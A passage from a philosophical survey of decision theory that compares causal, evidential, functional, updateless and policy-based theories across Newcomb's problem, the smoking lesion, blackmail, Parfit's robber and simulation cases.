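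Under Dai's rule, the answer depends on how the predictor works. If she ran an accurate model of the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm returns "one box" means supposing that the model did too, even if she ran it before the agent was born. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the agent takes one box. If she only checked the parents for a gene that is common among one-boxers, and the gene does not depend on what the algorithm returns, the agent should take both boxes.

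Gauthier's 1989 argument for one-boxing relied on a disposition that exists before the prediction and influences it. In this version, there is no disposition or intention for the predictor to detect, so his reasoning favours taking both boxes.

Choosing a policy therefore does not settle Newcomb's problem by itself. The causal and evidential versions of cohesive decision theory rank the same strategies using the same initial credences, yet they disagree about it just as CDT and EDT do.

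The causal version is hard to interpret even when the prediction comes after the agent's birth. If following a strategy means only performing certain acts, the prediction still comes before the relevant act, and the agent takes both boxes. If it also means being disposed to follow the strategy from the start, the strategy can cause the prediction, and the agent takes only one box. Meacham's formula refers only to acting in accordance with the strategy, but Meacham also says the theory prescribes what the agent would have bound itself to do, which suggests the second reading.

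Everitt and colleagues prove a related result about agents who make a series of choices and update as they go. An evidential agent can reach different conclusions depending on whether it treats only its next act or its whole plan as evidence. A causal agent has the same beliefs about its next observation whether it supposes only its next act or its whole plan, because later acts cannot cause earlier observations.

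In their example, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which it owes $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing is worth $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 for not signing. After the prediction it declines, so it never signs if the prediction was made before its birth. An evidential agent never needs the contract, because it expects to take one box anyway.

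### When a policy is evidence

Evidential agents face a different difficulty, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with a case called Evidential Blackmail. An AI system has invested in a company and gives a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million in either of two situations:

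- there is no scandal, and the system would pay on receiving the message
- there is a scandal, and the system would refuse

Otherwise, the researcher sends nothing. The message explains the whole arrangement.

Suppose the message arrives. Under EDT, the system reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying cannot prevent a scandal. The calculation looks different *ex ante*:

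| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay if the message arrives | message arrives, $100 million lost | no message, $150 million lost | $100.2 million |
| refuse if it arrives | no message, nothing lost | message arrives, $150 million lost | $0.6 million |

Evidential policy selection using the prior favours refusing by $99.6 million. Before any message arrives, the system's credence in a scandal is 0.4% conditional on either policy. The policy and the scandal become correlated only once the system updates on the message, because the researcher considered both when deciding whether to send it. The improvement therefore comes from using the prior rather than from comparing whole policies. UDT1, which evaluates one output at a time, would also refuse if it used the same conditional credences. CDT would refuse too, since paying costs an extra $100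 million whether or not there is a scandal.

Using the prior doesn't help if the policy and the bad outcome are already correlated in the prior. The standard example is the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer $1,000,000, and the chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. Suppose that 90% of people who smoke have the lesion, compared with 10% of those who don't. An evidential agent then calculates:

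- smoking: 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000
- not smoking: 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000

In the smoking lesion case, an agent who follows evidential decision theory gives up smoking, even though this cannot affect whether the agent has the lesion. Barnett argues that choosing policies evidentially makes the same mistake, so agents should evaluate policies by their causal effects. Barnett also cites a version of Evidential Blackmail as a reason to read Meacham's theory causally, but the case doesn't favor that reading, because an agent who follows the evidential version also refuses to pay.

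The argument from smoking depends on how the lesion works. In Barnett's model, the lesion influences the agent's policy directly. It might instead produce a craving that the agent can notice. The craving would then be an observation, and a policy would specify what to do with or without it. People with and without the lesion could then have the same policy, and the policy would not be evidence of the lesion.

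Treating a whole policy as evidence can even make matters worse. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people ill and also makes them want to pet cats. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being infected. It would lose 10 from illness and 4 from seeing a doctor, so it should see the doctor rather than accept an expected loss of 5. If the agent treats only its next act as evidence, it sees the doctor. But if it treats its whole policy as evidence, the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one makes it more confident that it is healthy, so it stays at home.

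### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to recommend both one-boxing and smoking. An agent who follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one gives 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will give the same answer if it is working, though neither affects the other. But if both calculators are pink, the colour of one does not depend on the colour of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the answers subjunctive dependence, and count causal dependence as a special case of it. An accurate prediction depends subjunctively on the agent's decision function, but a lesion does not.

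The theory is easiest to compare with CDT using a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Judea Pearl's *do* operation sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. If *V* is the agent's utility, *P* its credences, *G* its graph and *x* what it has observed, the theories choose the act *a* with the highest value of:

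CDT: E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

CDT changes the physical act, while FDT changes the output of the function, along with everything that depends on it. CDT also conditions on the observation, whereas FDT uses the observation only to identify which output to change, so FDT is updateless. This form of FDT chooses one output at a time, as UDT1 does, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects whole policies.

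To support their distinction between a predictor and a lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering two binding commitments to an agent who follows CDT. The agent would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that commitment would not protect it from cancer. The argument fails if the prediction comes before the agent's birth, since the agent would then refuse both commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on logical dependence itself to defend one-boxing in that version.

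This kind of dependence can also involve people who are not predicting anything. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that life without children is worth 10 to him, life with children 4, and never existing 0. If FDT recommends against having children, there is a 90% chance that he doesn't exist, so that recommendation is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. A recommendation in favour is worth 4, so if he follows FDT, he has children. A man in his position who followed CDT would remain childless and get 10.

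A functional theorist can reply that most men whose families follow a rule against having children never exist, so it is misleading to look only at those who do. This is the usual *ex ante* defence, but it is less persuasive here than in Newcomb's problem, because the father used the same rule as his child and did not act on a prediction of what the child would do.

### Supposing something impossible

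If the agent's function outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 and 1048 necessarily add up to 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that the function gives a different output, which is mathematically impossible. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Barnett concludes that if the agent uses classical logic to work out the consequences, it could "show" that any act it will not choose has an arbitrarily high utility, and FDT could recommend anything.

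Soares and Fallenstein found the same problem in one of their attempts to formalize Dai's theory. Their procedure starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some policy leads to it. Suppose it examines a program that always outputs "low", in a setting where "high" yields 3, "medium" yields 2 and "low" yields 1. One can prove that the program never outputs "medium", and therefore also that *if* it outputs "medium", the result is 3. So the procedure may pick "medium" as the best policy.

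The procedure does not make this mistake when it evaluates its own choice. If it chose a policy because it had proved that it would not choose it, the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible if its system of proof is sound. Soares and Fallenstein do not regard this as a full solution, since a good theory should also identify the best policy for other programs.

Schwarz adds that the suppositions break the rules of probability. An agent that imagines a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the output is false. It is also unclear what else the agent should suppose is different. If it supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem, it needs to know whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same. Otherwise, it might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

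Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main disadvantage compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may be contradictory. An agent also only needs to work out how a prediction of its act would change if its function had a different output. People seem to do this fairly well in ordinary life.

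The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because they don't yet know whether their supposition is false. But an agent that follows FDT may already be nearly certain that it will take one box, and must still suppose that it takes two.

Schwarz suggests avoiding the difficulty by having the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*". This could be true, since some possible agents choose *A*. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different function. They object that the predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change, the agent must also imagine that the model of its old function behaves like the new one, which is again impossible.

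This objection is good if the predictor studied the function in the abstract or a separate copy of the agent, but weaker if she studied this particular agent. We can suppose without contradiction that the agent had been different, and that she therefore studied a different agent and made a different prediction.

### A policy as a physical cause

Barnett builds a theory on this idea, called policy-based causal decision theory. The causal graph for Newcomb's problem includes a node for the agent's policy, which is a physical feature of the agent. One arrow runs from the policy to the act, and another from the policy to the prediction, which determines the contents of box B. CDT can use the same graph, but it changes the act and leaves the box alone. Barnett's agent changes the policy:

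EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*o* | do(POLICY = π_*a*)) × *u*(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and π_*a* means being the kind of agent who does *a* in this problem. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. In the Smoking Lesion problem, the lesion is a cause of the policy, not an effect, so the agent smokes. In Evidential Blackmail, the policy does not affect whether there is a scandal, so the agent refuses to pay. The theory gives the same advice as FDT in all three cases without supposing anything impossible.

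The advice depends on when the policy begins. Barnett says it begins with the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's way of deciding. For a person this is a collection of neurons, and for an AI system it is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. The initial state of the universe does not count, because it may determine the agent's policy but doesn't implement it.

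If the predictor acts before a person is born, the person's policy comes too late to cause the prediction, and Barnett's theory implies that the person should take both boxes. But an AI system should take one box if the predictor read its source code, even if nobody had run the program yet.

Barnett uses this to answer Soares and Fallenstein, who argued that a causal agent would give in to a blackmailer who has the agent's original code, even if the agent chose policies rather than acts. In Barnett's view, the original code is the policy, so a policy of refusing does affect the blackmailer's prediction.

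By the same principle, it matters how two agents came to share an algorithm. Suppose two students each build an agent, and the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both students copied the algorithm from the same whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, and each should cooperate. If the students wrote the same algorithm independently, neither agent's policy causes the other's, and each should defect. An agent that follows FDT would cooperate in both cases. Similarly, Barnett's theory would advise Schwarz's unhappy man to remain childless if he and his father arrived at their rule independently.

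Barnett's distinction avoids some strange results, but it makes cooperation depend on a detail that does not affect how the agents reason. It can also be hard to say what counts as part of the policy. Barnett acknowledges that the theory would recommend not smoking if the lesion counted as part of the agent's policy rather than an influence on it, and that any general way of drawing this line seems worryingly arbitrary.

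The table summarizes what the theories recommend. For the version before birth, it assumes that the agent is a person and that the predictor accurately modelled how the person decides. It also assumes that the lesion influences the policy itself.

| Theory | Newcomb, prediction after birth | Newcomb, prediction before birth | Smoking lesion | Evidential Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | smoke | refuse |
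| EDT | one box | one box | don't smoke | pay |
| Cohesive, causal | depends on the reading | two boxes | smoke | refuse |
| Cohesive, evidential | one box | one box | don't smoke | refuse |
| FDT | one box | one box | smoke | refuse |
| Barnett | one box | two boxes | smoke | refuse |

Barnett claims an advantage over Meacham, whose theory requires initial credences that are hard to specify and justify. Barnett's agent uses its current credences to consider what a different policy would have caused, but it must ignore anything it has observed since its policy began. In counterfactual mugging, for example, it pays even after seeing tails, and Barnett admits there is no compelling argument for this in that case. An AI system whose policy is its original source code has made all its observations since its policy began, so the credences it is allowed to use may not differ much from Meacham's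 initial ones.

In the graphical version of updateless decision theory that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the formula has the same form as Barnett's, but the node stands for the output of an abstract algorithm, and some of the arrows are logical. Barnett uses only physical nodes and causal arrows. This makes the graph easier to construct, but the agent then ignores copies that have no causal connection with its policy.

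The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn published a similar proposal in 2012. As Barnett explains it, Spohn's full graph of Newcomb's problem contains a node for the agent's decision situation, which causes both the act and the prediction. Spohn then simplifies the graph by removing that node and drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow represents only that the two have a common cause, and Spohn denies that it involves backward causation, even though it points from a later event to an earlier one. An agent who uses the simpler graph takes one box.

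Barnett believes that the two theories are equivalent, though it is unclear whether Spohn's agent would also ignore what it has observed. Soares and Fallenstein instead credit Spohn with independently discovering the logical idea behind Dai's theory. The two interpretations have different implications when the prediction is made before the agent is born. If the arrows in Spohn's full graph are causal, the agent's decision situation arises too late to cause the prediction, and the argument for one-boxing fails.

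## Whether a best policy makes each of its acts rational

Even if everyone agrees on the prior, on what varies with the policy, and on which policy is best, a defender of act selection can still deny that an agent should do what that policy prescribes. An agent may benefit from being someone who takes one box or refuses blackmail, but on this view that doesn't make either act rational when the time comes.

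### Parfit's armed robbery

The classic example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into Parfit's house and orders him to open the safe that holds his gold. Unless the robber gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting Parfit's children one by one, and the police are at least fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold is dangerous, because the robber may kill the family to stop them from reporting the number of his car. Refusing is also dangerous, because he may kill one child to prove that he is serious.

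Parfit imagines that a robber is threatening his children, and that he drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber to kill the children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that it was rational to take the drug, although it made him act irrationally.

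Gauthier objected that the crazy acts convince the robber and therefore benefit Parfit, so they would be rational on any theory. In his 2001 paper, Parfit answers by changing the case so that the robber sees him take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy acts then achieve nothing. While he waits for the robber to leave, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's early theory implies that even burning them is rational, since it results from a disposition worth having.

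The revised case is a strong objection to that theory, but a weaker one to Meacham and Dai. A disposition may tie several acts together, whereas a policy assigns a separate act to each situation. The robber responds to the drug and not to what Parfit does with his manuscripts, so the best policy is to take the drug and leave the manuscripts alone. If the drug makes that impossible, Parfit fails to follow the policy when he burns them.

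The real disagreement concerns acts that influence other people who foresee them. Barnett finds one in the original story. Once the robber has fled, Parfit would gain by writing down the car's number, but the robber left only because he expected Parfit not to write it down. Barnett therefore thinks it is rational not to record the number, even for someone sane at the time. The drug is still necessary because the robber, unlike Newcomb's predictor, can't tell what a sane Parfit would do.

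Parfit also has a more general reply to Gauthier, who had argued against David Lewis that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence must also accept the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy's success requires only the disposition to retaliate. Retaliation itself is an unwelcome side effect, and one can want the disposition without endorsing everything it leads to.

This describes deterrence well, because retaliation happens only after the policy has failed. It fits less naturally when a benefit depends on an accurate forecast of the act. If Newcomb's predictor never errs, nobody can gain from a disposition to one-box and then take both boxes. Even so, one-boxing doesn't put the million in the box, and a defender of act selection will say that this is what matters.

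### Wishing for an option and having it

James Joyce, a defender of CDT, explains this point by distinguishing the options an agent has from those it would like to have. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines which pair of options the agent faces:

| The predictor expected | One box pays | Both boxes pay |
|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |

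An agent who follows CDT would much rather be in the first row. But if it is in the second, it can only choose between nothing and $1,000, however much it wants better options.

Barnett reports Joyce's view but thinks it is mistaken. Barnett argues that choosing one box means choosing to be the kind of agent who takes one box, and to have been that kind of agent when the predictor made her forecast. A critic might object that people cannot choose what kind of agent to be. Barnett answers that a policy is just a collection of pairings between problems and acts, so anyone free to choose an act is free to choose among the policies that contain it.

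Barnett acknowledges that a defender of CDT could grant this and still regard the policy's other effects as irrelevant. The reply shows that an agent can have some control over its policy, but not that the agent should credit its present choice with a prediction somebody has already made.

### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

Schwarz makes the same complaint about functional decision theory (FDT) in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz considers this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and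 can no longer avoid it.

The advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches only people who seem likely to pay, making a mistake with probability *e*. A policy of paying costs (1 − *e*) × $1 on average, and a policy of refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000. Refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million. With a 99% accurate blackmailer, refusing costs $10,000 and paying costs 99 cents, so an updateless agent should pay too. Schwarz's objection therefore applies only when the blackmailer almost never errs, in which case a refuser receives the demand only through a very rare mistake.

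Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Supporters of FDT say its followers do better, but this is true only on some comparisons. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes how rarely they receive demands. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose. This is no more neutral than the comparison it replaces, because ignoring how a problem arose removes the advantage that policies are supposed to provide.

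Schwarz also proposes getting the benefits of refusing by changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. A similar change helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the woman cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, silence is better for her, because the two then serve a total of 2 years rather than 10. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 whatever she does.

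This resembles MacIntosh's proposal that a rational agent's desires should change before it makes a threat. It explains why evolution might have produced creatures who keep promises and resist threats, without requiring that they follow FDT. But it doesn't settle what an agent with ordinary selfish desires should do, and it doesn't lead to one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz accepts the second limitation because such problems practically never occur.

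### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives an example with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She explained in a note that she had predicted you would take the right box and had therefore planted the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

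CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box, because if your algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. The policy of taking the left box leads to death about once in 10²⁴ cases, while taking the right box nearly always costs $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy *ex ante* unless burning to death is as bad as losing $10²⁶.

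MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. This is act selection restricted to cases of certainty, so it is incompatible with all three proposals. Gauthier rejects it in the case where Ann helps Ben for 8 although she knows she could get 10 by leaving him. But his two-expectation test supports MacAskill's view of the bomb case, because someone who had resolved to go left would die by keeping the resolution, and would have lost only $100 if they had never made it.

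One defender of FDT argues against Guaranteed Payoffs with a less dramatic case. A predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent can win $2 or lose $1. Neither can force the other to pay, and the predictor pays only agents who it predicts would pay if they lost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that has lost should keep its dollar. But an agent known to follow this principle would not be paid if it won, so the bet is worth nothing to it. A policy of paying after a loss makes the bet worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

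The two cases have the same structure, and people's intuitions about them differ mainly because of the size of the loss. A supporter of policies can say that intuitions are unreliable about chances as small as one in a trillion trillion. Dean mentions another possible defence, that constrained maximization gives strange advice only when somebody has predicted wrongly, whereas straightforward maximization leads to bad results even when everyone predicts perfectly. This defence applies to the bomb and to Schwarz's blackmailer, but not to the bet or to counterfactual mugging, where the agent can lose to a perfect predictor through bad luck alone.

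The verdict also depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, which MacAskill leaves open. A comment below the critique points out that it may not have. In that case, the prediction depends only on what you would do with an empty left box, so an updateless agent takes the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left contains a bomb. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

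### When is a prediction a simulation?

MacAskill also objects to FDT's logical account of prediction. A predictor might rely only on knowing that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, without modelling the agent's algorithm. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere statistical correlation and recommends two-boxing. Demski suggested accepting that result. MacAskill answers that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

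There is also no sharp boundary between the two kinds of case. Suppose some physical condition makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money appears only because somebody examines the condition, works out that the person will one-box, and puts the money in. FDT presumably now recommends one-boxing. MacAskill imagines a series of intermediate cases in which the observers understand less and less of what they are doing, and finds it implausible that a tiny change somewhere in the series could reverse the right choice.

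There may be no definite fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when a familiar one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function if it means the opposite abroad. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct.

These are serious problems for FDT and for Dai's theory, which both rely on logical connections between programs. They don't affect Gauthier's theory, in which the farmers judge each other's sincerity, or the evidential version of Meacham's theory, which can use a correlation with nationality as well as it can use a simulation.

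### The gym membership

Much of the argument for policies relies on the principle that an agent should act as if it had made the best commitment. Barnett tests this principle with a case developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. Last year the gym offered a $100 discount to anyone who filled in a form saying that they intended to join. You can't remember whether you filled in the form, and your credence that you did is *p*.

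The best plan was to fill in the form and then join, for a gain of $50. But if you didn't fill in the form, joining now loses you $50. The expected value of signing is therefore

*p* × $50 − (1 − *p*) × $50 = $(100*p* − 50),

and you should sign only if *p* is at least 0.5. If *p* is 0.1, signing has an expected loss of $40. Someone who acts as if they had made the best commitment would sign anyway.

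To fix this, Barnett counts two policies as different only if they prescribe different acts in the present decision. You then choose between being someone who signs and being someone who doesn't, and neither policy specifies what you did last year. Your credence that you filled in the form stays at *p* under both, so the calculation gives 100*p* − 50 again.

A critic could call this ad hoc, because policies could also specify last year's act. The best such policy would be to fill in the form and sign, which brings back the bad advice. Barnett replies that someone who is uncertain about a past act is already treating it as independent of the policy they now control. The principle about commitments therefore holds only for agents without this uncertainty.

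Meacham's theory, as stated, cannot use this repair. A comprehensive strategy covers last year's decision as well as this year's, and the formula evaluates each strategy by assuming that the agent follows it. This assumption implies that you filled in the form, so the theory recommends signing even if you are almost sure that you forgot to fill it in. The theory gives the drinker at the bar bad advice for the same reason, although her lapse is in the future. The problem disappears if you know that you sent the form but the post may have lost it, because every strategy then carries the same risk of a lost form.

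But if policies differ only in the present act, as the repair requires, a copy that knows it is number 1 cannot choose a policy that also settles what copy 2 will do. Dai revised UDT1 to solve this problem. Judging whole policies helps an agent coordinate its decisions, but it makes it easy to assume that the agent has carried out the rest of the policy.

### Does rationality have to pay?

Greene gives the fullest defence of the idea that rational agents should be the ones who succeed. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can prevent people from getting what they want, and Greene finds it odd to treat rationality as one more obstacle. If two agents have the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, the one who tends to do better should be the more rational.

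Greene would test decision theories much as a pharmacist tests drugs. The theorist describes an agent's beliefs, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out the average results of using different theories there. The test is fair only if the agent's beliefs match the real chances, its ability to calculate is unlimited, and the theory it uses affects its rewards only through what the theory leads it to do.

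The last condition answers an objection that Schwarz and MacAskill both raise. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes followers of FDT, and MacAskill imagines a world where they are burned at the stake. Greene argues that such cases don't count against a decision theory, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu medicine wouldn't show that the medicine doesn't work. Newcomb's problem meets the condition because the contents of the opaque box depend only on the predicted choice.

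The test also separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, because the theory an agent adopts can influence a later prediction but not who gets the lesion.

But the experiment cannot show that theories, rather than acts, are the right thing to test. Greene accepts that an experiment on acts would favour two-boxing. The case for testing theories rests on the idea that rationality should not be a handicap. Defenders of act selection can reject that idea and accept that rational agents sometimes end up poor.

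Greene's approach has limits even for those who share its aim. If the predictor acts before the agent is born, no theory the agent adopts can influence the predictor, so the experiment would test whatever produced the agent. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. He finds fault with each of the older proposals. Gauthier's early theory doesn't specify when to evaluate a plan, and McClennen's helps only those who had a chance to make a resolution.

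Meacham's theory must be causal to recommend smoking, but its advice in Newcomb's problem then depends on the agent's initial credence that the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, the expected gain from one-boxing outweighs the $1,000 only if that credence exceeds about 0.001. It is hard to say what an agent with no evidence should believe about the date.

### Do the two sides answer different questions?

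Both sides may be right if one experiment tests acts and another tests theories, and MacAskill makes a proposal of this kind. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing out the queen too early than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, the standard for right acts may differ from the best procedure for choosing them. MacAskill reads FDT as a theory of the best procedure and CDT and EDT as standards for acts, so on this reading FDT is not really their rival.

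MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, rules and characters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even if it is right to be a cooperative person, for instance because others can recognise cooperative people and prefer to deal with them. Cooperating is then an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. This extends Parfit's position on the robbery to everything an agent might evaluate.

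However, the compromise doesn't reproduce the verdicts of updateless decision theory. An agent that has seen Omega's coin land tails will favour being disposed to pay only if it evaluates dispositions from its position before the toss, and whether it should do so is part of the dispute.

Demski also resists the compromise, attributing it to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann and finding it in MacAskill's critique. Cole Wyeth similarly separates a theory of actions from a theory of policies. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski argues that a decision problem should always come with a clear account, which Demski calls the "construction", of how agents get into it. A warning about a predictor's rare error implies that other outcomes were possible, so Demski thinks it fair to judge agents by how they do across all of them.

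Demski has since developed this reply by contrasting two views of decision theory, as advice to somebody who already has certain beliefs and options, or as the design of a procedure for making decisions. A designer needs to know what would happen if agents with a given procedure faced the problem, and whether the beliefs that the problem assigns to them would then be accurate. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a procedure if those beliefs would be accurate.

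The smoking lesion problem fails this test for CDT. Everyone who follows CDT smokes, with or without the lesion, so smoking is not a sign of cancer among these agents. An agent who knows that it follows CDT cannot consistently believe that the statistics apply to it. Transparent Newcomb passes, because we can work out what the predictor will do and how much the agent will receive for any procedure the agent follows. Agents whose procedures take one box receive more on average.

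This is a useful test of whether a problem makes sense, but it doesn't settle which average matters. MacAskill's case can be coherently constructed with a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Averaged over everyone who enters it, agents who would go left do better. Among those who see the bomb, agents who go right lose $100 and those who go left die. Demski's design view favours the first average, but the person asking for advice has already seen the bomb.

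The gym case also shows why people need advice about situations that a well-designed agent would avoid. Such an agent would have filled in the form, so it should have a high credence that it did. Someone who probably forgot still has to decide whether to join. It wouldn't help that person to hear that the problem isn't calibrated for the better procedure, as Demski could reply. Meacham made a similar complaint about defences of CDT that assume the man in the desert has a coin to toss.

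Demski also argues from what it means to be a single agent. An agent's decisions normally serve a shared purpose, so good advice should not make them conflict. Act selection makes them conflict in counterfactual mugging, because before the toss the agent would commit itself to paying, and afterwards it refuses. But Demski allows that an agent may care only about the world that turns out to be real. When such an agent learns the result of the toss, it also learns which world it cares about, so it can refuse without abandoning its purpose.

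### Keeping faith with one's past self

A recent suggestion keeps the updateless verdicts without calling the acts rational. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, so an agent should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on, it refuses blackmailers and pays Omega in order to keep that commitment. The theory of rational choice can stay unchanged, with a separate theory of commitment to specify what the general commitment covers.

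This makes the behaviour easier to understand. People get up early because they decided to the night before, and some would feel they had betrayed themselves if they stayed in bed. A person who takes the box with the bomb would be acting on an extreme form of the same loyalty to an earlier decision, and could admit that the act was terrible for them.

The suggestion faces two difficulties that arose for Gauthier. First, drinking Kavka's toxin has no benefits of its own, while getting up early usually does. People who know they will see no reason to drink may not be able to form the intention just by resolving to be loyal. Second, a commitment can influence only predictions made after it, so an agent that follows CDT has no causal reason to extend it to a prediction made last week. FDT would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor had modelled the agent's algorithm accurately.

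Calling the behaviour loyalty also doesn't settle how much loyalty a past self deserves. Gauthier would release the agent from a commitment that had made its life worse, while Meacham and Dai would not. Even if we let defenders of act selection decide what counts as "rational", the agent must still decide whether to keep the commitment when it turns out badly.

### When the agent might be a simulation

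Another approach tries to arrive at the best policy by choosing individual acts. A reader of Schwarz's critique argued that someone who receives a blackmail demand may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real. A follower of CDT who cannot be sure may have reason to act as the best policy prescribes. Cooper and colleagues work out when this is possible.

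In one variant of Newcomb's problem that they consider, the predictor is only 75% accurate. She tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she fills box B at random. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills box B if and only if the simulation takes only box B. The agent could be in any of three positions: the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Under a rule called Generalised Thirding, the agent's credence in each position is proportional to the number of copies of itself it expects there, so each credence is 1/3.

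In the simulation, one-boxing causes the real agent to gain $1,000,000. In the other two positions it loses $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

The choice of rule matters when the payoffs are closer. Suppose box A contains $400,000. *Ex ante*, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. With a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, CDT still favours one-boxing, by about $66,667. A rival rule, "Halfing", gives heads and tails a credence of 1/2 each, so the agent's credence in being the simulation is only 1/4. CDT then favours two-boxing by $50,000, so the agent doesn't follow the best policy.

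The general results concern agents who may choose at random, so a policy specifies a probability for each act. A dependence function describes how the behaviour of predictors, twins or other parts of the world varies with those probabilities. A policy is acceptable to CDT if, when the agent expects to follow it, no act has a higher causal expected utility than any act the policy gives a positive probability. "*Ex ante*" has its evidential sense here, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent has it.

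| Dependence function | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts that can be written without negative coefficients | Simulations can reproduce the problem exactly, and every *ex ante* best policy is acceptable to CDT |
| continuous | In increasingly accurate simulation models, some sequence of policies acceptable to CDT approaches the set of *ex ante* best policies |
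| differentiable | With beliefs that correctly represent the effects of small changes in the policy, every *ex ante* best policy is acceptable to CDT |
| possibly discontinuous | In at least one problem, the only *ex ante* best policy is unacceptable to CDT under every theory of self-location that meets two conditions |

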